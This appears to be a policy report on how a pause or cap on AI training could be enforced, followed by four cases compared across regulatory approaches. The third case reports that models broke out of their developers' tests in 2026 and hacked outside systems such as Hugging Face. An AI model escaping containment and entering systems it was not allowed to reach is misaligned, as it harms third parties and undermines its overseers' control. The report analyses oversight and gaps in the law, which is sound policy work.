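Enforcers could look next at data centres. The Senate's moratorium bill uses 20 megawatts as one of its tests, which is roughly enough power for 11,400 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the usual unit in these proposals. An H100 draws about 0.7 kilowatts, or 1.4 with its share of the server and network, and 1.75 if cooling and other losses add a quarter. Newer chips draw more power but do more computation per watt, so the same site would hold fewer chips but have more computing capacity. Belfield's example of a very large site, Amazon's 960-megawatt campus beside a nuclear power plant, would hold about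 550,000 H100s on the same assumptions.

The table combines this power estimate with Scher and colleagues' judgements about which sites governments could find. It uses their assumption about speed, which works out at about 10^15 useful operations a second per chip.

| H100s or equivalent | Power | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^26 operations | Could governments find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
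| 100,000 | 175 MW | 3 hours | 12 days | Yes, it is hard to hide |
| 11,400 | 20 MW | 1 day | 100 days | Probably |
| 1,000 | 1.75 MW | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 175 kW | 4 months | 32 years | Difficult |
| 16 | 28 kW | 2 years | 200 years | Very difficult |

How enforceable a cap is depends heavily on its level. To finish within a year, a developer would need about 3,200 chips for a training run of 10^26 operations, California's threshold, but only 32 for a run of 10^24.

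To enforce a pause on training, regulators would need to know what a data centre is computing as well as where it is. Under the U.S. Senate bill, the Department of Energy would publish quarterly reports on every AI data centre, covering its energy and water use, noise, wages and finances, but the reports would not have to include the number of chips or what they compute. The reports may be enough to enforce a ban on construction, but they would not reveal a large training run in an existing building.

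### Cloud customers and the British bill

Cloud companies know who rents their chips, how many and for how long. Section 12 of ControlAI's draft of the British superintelligence bill would give the government access to this information. The Home Secretary could designate companies that supply computing power for AI, starting with those that have a significant share of the national total, and would publish a list of those designated.

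Each designated company would keep a register of its customers, recording how much computing power each one receives and its purpose, "so far as is known to the provider". It would also regularly report to the government its total capacity and the share going to each large customer. Regulations would define "large".

Suppose a provider has 50,000 chips and one customer rents 10,000 of them for 90 days. The return would show that the customer has a fifth of the capacity. At the speed assumed in the table, those chips could perform about 8 × 10^25 operations in that time, well above the EU's threshold. But the return would look the same if the customer were running a popular chatbot rather than training a model, and the register would help only if the customer had described its purpose honestly.

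The draft therefore adds a reporting duty like the one banks have for money laundering. Any provider, designated or not, would have to tell the Home Secretary if it knew or suspected that someone was using its computing power in connection with an offence under the act. The government would publish guidance on what should arouse suspicion. Providers that failed to comply could face a civil penalty, so cautious ones would probably report too much. Inspectors could then enter business premises and test an AI system without the developer watching, so that the developer couldn't prepare its models for the same tests.

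Developers that own their computers would be harder to monitor. They seem to count as providers, because the definition includes anyone who "controls" computing power in the UK. But the register covers those a provider makes computing power available to, so a developer's own use might appear only as part of its total capacity.

### Electricity records and staff

Twenty megawatts is roughly the average demand of 16,000 American homes. A grid operator usually knows about a new connection of that size well before anyone switches it on, and satellites can photograph the substations and cooling equipment. Electricity records can therefore be used to check a country's list of declared sites. They are much less useful for small clusters, and they don't show whether a site is running AI or other computing. More efficient chips would also make sites harder to spot, which is one reason Scher and colleagues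 would restrict research on chip design.

Staff can report things that meters can't measure, such as a secret project or a new training method. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Their proposed treaty would have American and Chinese officials interview researchers, and would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The British draft would let people report offences anonymously, and would give them immunity from prosecution if they had acted in good faith and tried to prevent the breach.

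People inside AI companies do tell outsiders about their work, as Mills's report on Anthropic's and OpenAI's unreleased models shows. But an employee at a military laboratory takes a much greater risk by speaking, and a project with five researchers may have nobody who wants to.

### An inspectorate and a treaty

Belfield's International AI Agency would set safety standards, check compliance and help countries share the benefits of AI. The agency would promote safe frontier development rather than pause it, but a pause would need many of the same inspectors. They would start by comparing companies' published policies with what the companies do, and later visit data centres to check that nobody had tampered with the monitoring equipment.

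Countries would have a strong reason to join the agency, because under a companion "Secure Chips Agreement" members would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. Belfield thinks the threat of losing access to chips would work because they go out of date within a few years, so a country couldn't rely on a stockpile. He thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, because of espionage fears and the dispute over export controls. An agency without China could make development in member countries safer, but it couldn't assure them that China had stopped its own development.

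Scher and colleagues give China a central role in their proposed treaty, as an equal partner of the United States. The treaty's caps are so far below today's frontier that even DeepSeek-V3, from 2024, would have exceeded them.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Allowed with approval from American and Chinese inspectors, using only listed methods |
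| Above 10^24 | Prohibited, apart from authorised exceptions such as medical AI |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10^23 | Prohibited |

People could keep using existing models. Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips or the equivalent (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. Governments would register all such clusters within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

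The treaty would also prohibit or monitor research that improves AI chips or makes general-purpose training more efficient. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

If one country suspected another of hiding something, it could ask for a challenge inspection, and inspectors would have to get access within 24 hours. But an executive council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence services and, if the evidence was strong, on sanctions or what the draft calls "Protective Actions". These include cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. The parties would agree not to retaliate against a measured strike, but it is hard to imagine a nuclear power keeping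 that promise.

An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scher and colleagues accept that there is no political will yet for their own treaty, and that it would give up America's technological lead.

### What the missile treaty teaches

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. For thirteen years, each could inspect designated sites on the other's territory where such missiles had once been made. At the factory gates, inspectors could weigh any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, and in some cases X-ray it, without going inside.

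The treaty is a useful precedent for AI because the two governments deeply distrusted each other and still accepted foreign inspectors. They also found a check that revealed cheating while exposing few other secrets. Counting chips as they leave a few known factories would work similarly.

The comparison is weaker once the chips reach a data centre. The treaty banned a whole class of missile, so finding even one would prove a violation. AI chips are legal, so inspectors would have to know what they are computing. The missiles also belonged to governments, while most chips belong to companies with customers to protect. A few hidden missiles would hardly have changed the balance of power, whereas Scher and colleagues believe one hidden superintelligence could kill everyone.

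The missile treaty eventually failed when the United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of breaking it. Good monitoring can expose a violation, but the other side still has to decide how to respond.

### Progress that chip counts miss

Better algorithms undermine any fixed cap because they make training more efficient without new chips. Sixteen H100s take about two years to perform 10^24 operations. If training became three times as efficient each year, the rate Scher and colleagues assume, then after three years those chips could produce an equally capable model in 27 days. At the more recent estimate of six times a year, they would need less than four days. A long pause would require either inspecting ever smaller computers or stopping research into better algorithms.

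Scher and colleagues propose banning the research, though they admit that this is normally a bad idea. The ban would also be the hardest part of the treaty to enforce in the United States, where courts are much more likely to protect published research than model weights. A pause of six months or a year could leave out the ban, because efficiency would improve much less in that time.

Training and ordinary use of a model run on the same chips, but the chips in a large training run have to exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions. Slow connections between chips would therefore allow ordinary use but prevent most large-scale training. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the declared work and compare the results. Reinforcement learning makes the distinction less clear, because much of the computing goes into having the model attempt tasks, which closely resembles ordinary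 use.

Automated AI research is even harder to detect, because an existing model can do it without any training run. The draft treaty concentrates on training because it assumed, in August 2025, that existing models could not speed up AI research much by themselves. Amodei's more recent statement that AI is already speeding up AI research casts doubt on this assumption. If he is right, inspectors would also need to know what the models are working on, and according to the draft, this monitoring would be more invasive.

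Companies and armies would resist such monitoring. Belfield recalls that the American drug industry lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets. One solution is to build monitoring into the chips, so that they report what kind of work they are doing without revealing its content. Scher and colleagues expect it would take two to five years to develop a version secure against a competent government. Until then, they would rely on on-site inspectors, with more automated checks at military sites, and would switch off any chips that nobody could verify.

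Countries outside the agreement are a smaller problem at first, because they can't easily make advanced chips. Scher and colleagues guess that if only the United States and China stopped, another country would catch up within a couple of years. Members could refuse to sell chips to countries that stayed out. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the chips, could take part without signing, as it already does with nuclear inspections.

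These difficulties matter much less for a short pause at the frontier than for a permanent global cap. A one-year halt to training runs above 10^26 operations would mostly involve a small number of companies and large, known sites. A low cap that lasted for decades would also require governments to police research and find small clusters.

### Where governments stand

No major government had publicly agreed to a pause or a cap on AI training by early December 2026. In September, the G20 countries published *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), a voluntary text about training workers that contains no limits on AI development. ControlAI's draft bill would require the British government to seek a worldwide ban on superintelligence and to hold a ministerial meeting on the risks every six months, but the government has declined to support it.

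The United States and China agreed to a new round of AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). By September, fears of a catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the next summit, but the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) warned against expecting the two leaders to slow its development. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that they finished their two days in Washington without a formal AI agreement.

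The White House announced a regular dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

The White House said the U.S. and China had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese version of the deal calls it AI throughout. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, and neither quoted passage mentions limits on chips, training or research. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports that China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, which suggests it was not preparing to stop.

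On November 11, the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries had begun a dialogue on AI. Scher and colleagues list setting up hotlines between the two governments and finding out where the world's AI chips are among the steps to take before any treaty exists.

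## Four test cases under each approach

Some rules on risky uses and frontier developers are already in force, but a pause and most approval requirements are still only proposals. One way to compare the approaches is to suppose the proposals had also become law and apply each approach to the same four cases.

### A hiring tool that rejects older applicants

Suppose a vendor trains a hiring tool on a retailer's past hires, who were mostly young. The tool learns to give lower scores to people who left school before 1990. It rejects capable applicants in their fifties, although nobody designed it to use age.

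Age discrimination in hiring was illegal long before AI, so a rejected applicant can sue if she finds out what happened. In 2023, the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a US government lawsuit alleging that it had set its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One applicant noticed because she applied twice with different birth dates and got an interview only as the younger person. The retailer's tool contains no such explicit rule, so the older applicants it rejects would have to argue that a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms older people. Two federal appeals courts have held that the federal age discrimination law allows only employees, not job applicants, to make this argument.

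Duties on risky uses suit this case best because they can apply before anyone is rejected. The EU will require vendors to examine their data for bias from December 2027, and Colorado will require notice and human review from January 2027. Neither set of duties applies in early December 2026. Colorado's act also has a gap for tools that employers build themselves. Its definition of a developer excludes companies that build a tool only for internal purposes, so these employers have a deployer's duties, but nobody has to document the tool's known limitations.

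The other approaches would do almost nothing for the applicant. California's SB 53 covers risks of mass casualties and billion-dollar losses, and the hiring tool may run on a model too small for the law to cover. An approval authority could in principle test hiring tools for age bias, but the bills in Congress focus mainly on catastrophic risks from frontier models. A pause would leave the tool in service, since it can run for years on an existing model.

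### An open-weight model that criminals adapt for fraud

In the second case, a company publishes a model's weights. A gang retrains the model to ignore its safeguards and imitate a bank's staff, then steals $2,000 from each of 100,000 people, or $200 million in total.

The gang has committed fraud, and prosecutors can charge its members if the police can find them. Duties on risky uses add little, because people committing fraud will not arrange human oversight or post a notice. Lawmakers can at least keep these duties from hindering people who fight fraud, as Colorado's act does by exempting technology for preventing it.

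Rules for developers look more promising, since the developer chose to publish the weights, but the EU's AI Act has lighter rules for open models. A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights, architecture and information on its use doesn't have to write the technical documentation that regulators and vendors would otherwise get. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, or to "open" models whose licences forbid commercial use. The Act also exempts open-source AI systems from many of its rules, unless the systems are high-risk, so the vendor of a hiring tool keeps its duties even if it releases the tool as open source.

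These rules do not make anyone clearly responsible for the gang's version. Someone who retrains a model can become the provider of a new one, but the European Commission's indicative threshold for this is a third of the computing power used to train the original, and removing safeguards takes far less. A hobbyist who published an "uncensored" version that the gang then downloaded would also fall below the threshold. The original developer remains responsible for the model it released, but if regulators make the developer withdraw it, existing copies will still work.

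The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts making a model available for copying or modification as deployment, so a frontier developer must publish a report when it releases the weights. But the act covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and only developers who have used, or intend to use, that much computing power to train them, which excludes the gang and the hobbyist. The fraud is not a catastrophic risk under the act because the total loss is below $1 billion and comes from many separate thefts. People also direct the scheme, and the act's theft category covers only theft by a model acting without meaningful human oversight.

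An approval requirement could keep the gang from getting these weights. But writing a convincing fake message from a bank takes only ordinary language skill, and an authority that refused every model with that skill would end the open publication of useful language models. Curl and Rozenshtein argue more generally that regulation further up the chain is blunter. A pause could delay more persuasive models, but it would not remove the weights people have already downloaded.

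Some of the best protection comes from outside AI law. Curl and Rozenshtein distinguish between weakening attackers and strengthening defenders, and bank rules can strengthen defenders. Since October 2024, British payment firms have generally had to reimburse customers who are tricked into sending money to fraudsters, up to £85,000 per claim. This gives the firms a reason to stop suspicious payments, whether a person or a model wrote the scam message.

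### A model that breaks out of its developer's tests

The third case resembles the incidents of summer 2026, when models entered other organisations' systems during their developers' own tests. The victim could sue for negligence, and its claim would be stronger if the developer had left open an internet connection that it should have closed. But the victim must first discover the intrusion, and its losses may be too small to justify a lawsuit. A duty on deployers would not help, because no customer is using the model.

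Article 2(8) of the EU's AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real-world conditions". But the Act uses that term for trials that a provider deliberately runs outside a laboratory or simulation, and OpenAI and Anthropic had meant to keep their models contained.

The position may change if the developer later sells the model. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, points out that providers of models with systemic risk must manage the risk throughout the model's life, including development before release. The EU's rules might therefore cover a careless test of a model that later reaches the market, but not the same test of a model that the company never releases or uses for anything else. This is strange, because the victim suffers the same intrusion either way.

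SB 53 covers internal use more directly. A large developer that broke its own safety framework by running a badly isolated test could face a penalty, though it would probably not have to report a break-in that hurt nobody. The legislature chose to keep the reporting duty narrow. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, amendments limited some categories of reportable incident to those that result in harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

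*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote the act, considers the omission a mistake. OpenAI asked California to strengthen the act a month after its models broke into Hugging Face (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Broadening the definition of an incident would be a fairly simple fix, but the incident would still be reported only after the break-in.

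Requiring approval would help only if developers had to get it before training a model or using it internally. A pause on training larger models would let developers continue testing the ones they have, including models that can already hack. Banning those tests as well would prevent some accidents, but developers would lose one of their main ways of finding out whether a model is dangerous.

### A model that never leaves the company

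In the last case, a developer trains a model, does not release it, and runs a thousand copies that write code, carry out experiments and help design the next model. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* why such a model can be riskier than one on sale. Internally, companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let them edit experimental code or start training runs. Customers and outside researchers, who might notice a problem with a public product, never see the internal one.

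Internal models are also often the most capable. According to the May 2026 version of Pistillo's commentary, the evaluation group METR estimated that internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones in February and March 2026. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release.

Nobody outside the company has suffered any harm, so there is nothing to sue over. Using AI for research isn't one of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act. Any law that covers this model would probably do so through rules for its developer.

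### What EU law says about internal use

The EU's rules for general-purpose models apply when a provider places a model on the market. Article 3 defines this as first making the model available on the EU market, which means supplying it "for distribution or use" there "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge. In everyday language, a model that no outsider can use is not on the market. Pistillo considers a broader reading, in which a company also supplies a model by making it available for its own business. Commission guidelines support this reading by including use for internal processes among their examples.

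The broader reading is difficult to reconcile with another of the Act's terms, "putting into service", which expressly includes supply for the provider's "own use in the Union" but applies only to AI systems. If placing a model on the market already included internal use, the two terms would mean almost the same thing.

Pistillo therefore prefers a less direct argument. To do research, a model needs tools, access to code and computing power, and adding these makes it part of an AI system. When staff start using the system, the company puts it into service. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats a provider's model as placed on the market once the provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. On this reading, the rules for models cover the internal research model even if the company never sells it.

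A company could respond by citing the Act's research exemptions. Article 2(8) would protect it while it was developing and testing the model, but not once the model was doing regular work. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a provider builds and deploys for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Because of the word "sole", this exemption would not cover a general-purpose model that also writes code for the company's products.

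The definition of scientific research is less clear. Pistillo borrows a distinction from EU chemicals law, which separates research to develop products from scientific research, defined as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, training a small model to study how deception arises would be scientific, while using an agent to make the next commercial model's training more efficient would not. The analogy has limits because scale alone doesn't make research commercial, as the Large Hadron Collider shows.

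The company could also cite Recital 97, which says the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. But research that produces the next commercial model looks fairly essential to the product, and the recital adds that models with systemic risk should always remain subject to the relevant obligations.

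Where the system is used may matter more than any of these exemptions. If a Californian company lets its staff in Dublin use the research system, it has arguably put the system into service in the EU. If only staff in San Francisco use the system or its results, the Act probably doesn't apply. Pistillo concludes that whether the Act covers internal deployment is an open question. The argument for covering a commercial research system that staff use in Europe seems stronger than the argument against, but a company could reasonably contest it.

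The EU's code of practice is quite demanding for models within the Act's scope. It treats the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Developers that sign it must assess risk throughout a model's life, and may continue developing or using the model only if they judge the risk acceptable. But the code can't extend the Act to models the Act doesn't cover. Kwon and Casper also note that the detailed report on a model is due only when the developer places the model on the market. For a purely internal model, regulators would mainly see the developer's general safety framework and any reports of serious incidents.

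### What California requires inside the company

SB 53 expressly mentions internal use, which avoids the argument about markets. A large developer must review its risk assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or decides to "use it extensively internally". The developer normally sends the state risk summaries every three months, but it can choose another reasonable schedule.

The act does not define "extensively". Fifty researchers who try a model for a week are probably not using it extensively, and 2,000 employees who rely on it every day probably are, but the company has to decide where the line falls. A developer does not have to publish a report on a model used only inside the company, because that duty begins when it makes the model available to others. The summaries are confidential, and amendments removed an earlier requirement to publish the assessments.

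The state receives only summaries, and the act gives it no right to the underlying test results. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that the company assesses in January, then changes every day in February by training it further and connecting it to new tools. Each change may look minor, and the company decides which are large enough to require a new disclosure. By the time the company sends its next summary in March, the system may have quite different abilities.

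None of this applies if the company has never trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and outsiders would struggle to check whether it has. New York's act will help slightly, because it requires large frontier developers to register with the state and renew every two years. The state will know which companies it regulates, but not which models they use internally.

The federal bill S. 2938 would give officials access to code, training data and weights on request. But Kwon and Casper point out that officials can't ask a company for material if they don't know the law covers that company, and a company with only internal models may give no outward sign that it is covered. A rule requiring approval before training would make the company responsible for coming forward. It still wouldn't cover an old model that the company later used for research, unless that new use also needed approval.

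The effect of a pause depends on what it stops. A cap on training compute would let the thousand copies keep working, and might make their work more valuable, since better algorithms would be one of the few legal ways to make progress. The British draft bill would cover the case directly by making automated AI research an offence, but enforcers would have to distinguish forbidden research from ordinary coding on the same computers.

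### Where the approaches help or hinder each other

A country can adopt several of these approaches at once, and Bommasani and colleagues describe their own principles for California as a package. Protecting a rejected job applicant requires duties on the vendor and the employer, and even the strictest pause would not help her. For a model that nobody outside the company has used, the duty has to fall on the developer, because an employer's notice or human review will not affect it. These rules bind different people and barely interfere with each other.

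Some rules work against each other when combined, however. Suppose an authority takes six months to approve a model's release, but the developer can use it internally from the start. For those six months, only the developer's staff can use the model, which gives the developer a strong reason to use it for research. Stricter rules on publishing weights could have a similar effect. A law that delays release therefore also needs a rule on internal use, or it will make the fourth case more common.

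If one regulator has to enforce all the approaches, it also has to divide its money and staff among them. A hypothetical agency with ten technical experts has 120 person-months of work a year. Reviewing one frontier model takes four experts three months, so reviewing eight a year takes 96 person-months. If checking a hiring tool takes one person-month, the agency can check 24 tools in the remaining time, compared with 120 if it reviewed no frontier models. If some of the experts also had to inspect for compliance with a pause, the agency could check even fewer tools.

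This conflict is partly avoidable. Separate agencies make sense anyway, because an expert on hacking is not necessarily good at investigating age discrimination. Fees from frontier developers could also pay for reviewing their models. But Colorado has budgeted for only two-fifths of a post to enforce its new act, which suggests that legislatures do not always fund the rules they pass.

Another conflict could arise if Congress paired federal duties on frontier developers with a bar on state AI laws. If the bar covered only rules on building models, as the sponsors of the Great American AI Act intend, the applicant in Colorado would probably keep her notice and human review. A broader bar could remove both in exchange for rules about risks unrelated to her application.

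The table assumes that the proposed laws are in force and that regulators can enforce them.

| Case | Liability for misuse | Duties on risky uses | Duties on frontier developers | Approval | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool rejects older applicants | After rejection, against the employer and perhaps the vendor; the applicant must find out why | Before and after rejection, on both companies; untested or unreported bias may remain | Almost no help | Only if it covers hiring tools | No help |
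| Criminals adapt an open-weight model for fraud | After the theft, against the gang, if police find it | Little effect on criminals | Some duties before publication; nobody clearly answers for the altered model | Can stop publication, at a high cost to open models | Can delay stronger models; existing copies remain |
| Model enters outside systems during tests | After the break-in, against the developer, if the victim discovers it | No help | Safety framework beforehand; reporting gaps afterwards | Helps if required before training or internal use | Helps only if it prevents such models or stops the tests |
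| Internal model speeds up AI research | Nothing to sue over until harm occurs | No help under current lists | California requires confidential summaries above its threshold; EU coverage is uncertain | Helps if it covers training and internal use | Helps if it covers automated research, but is hard to enforce |
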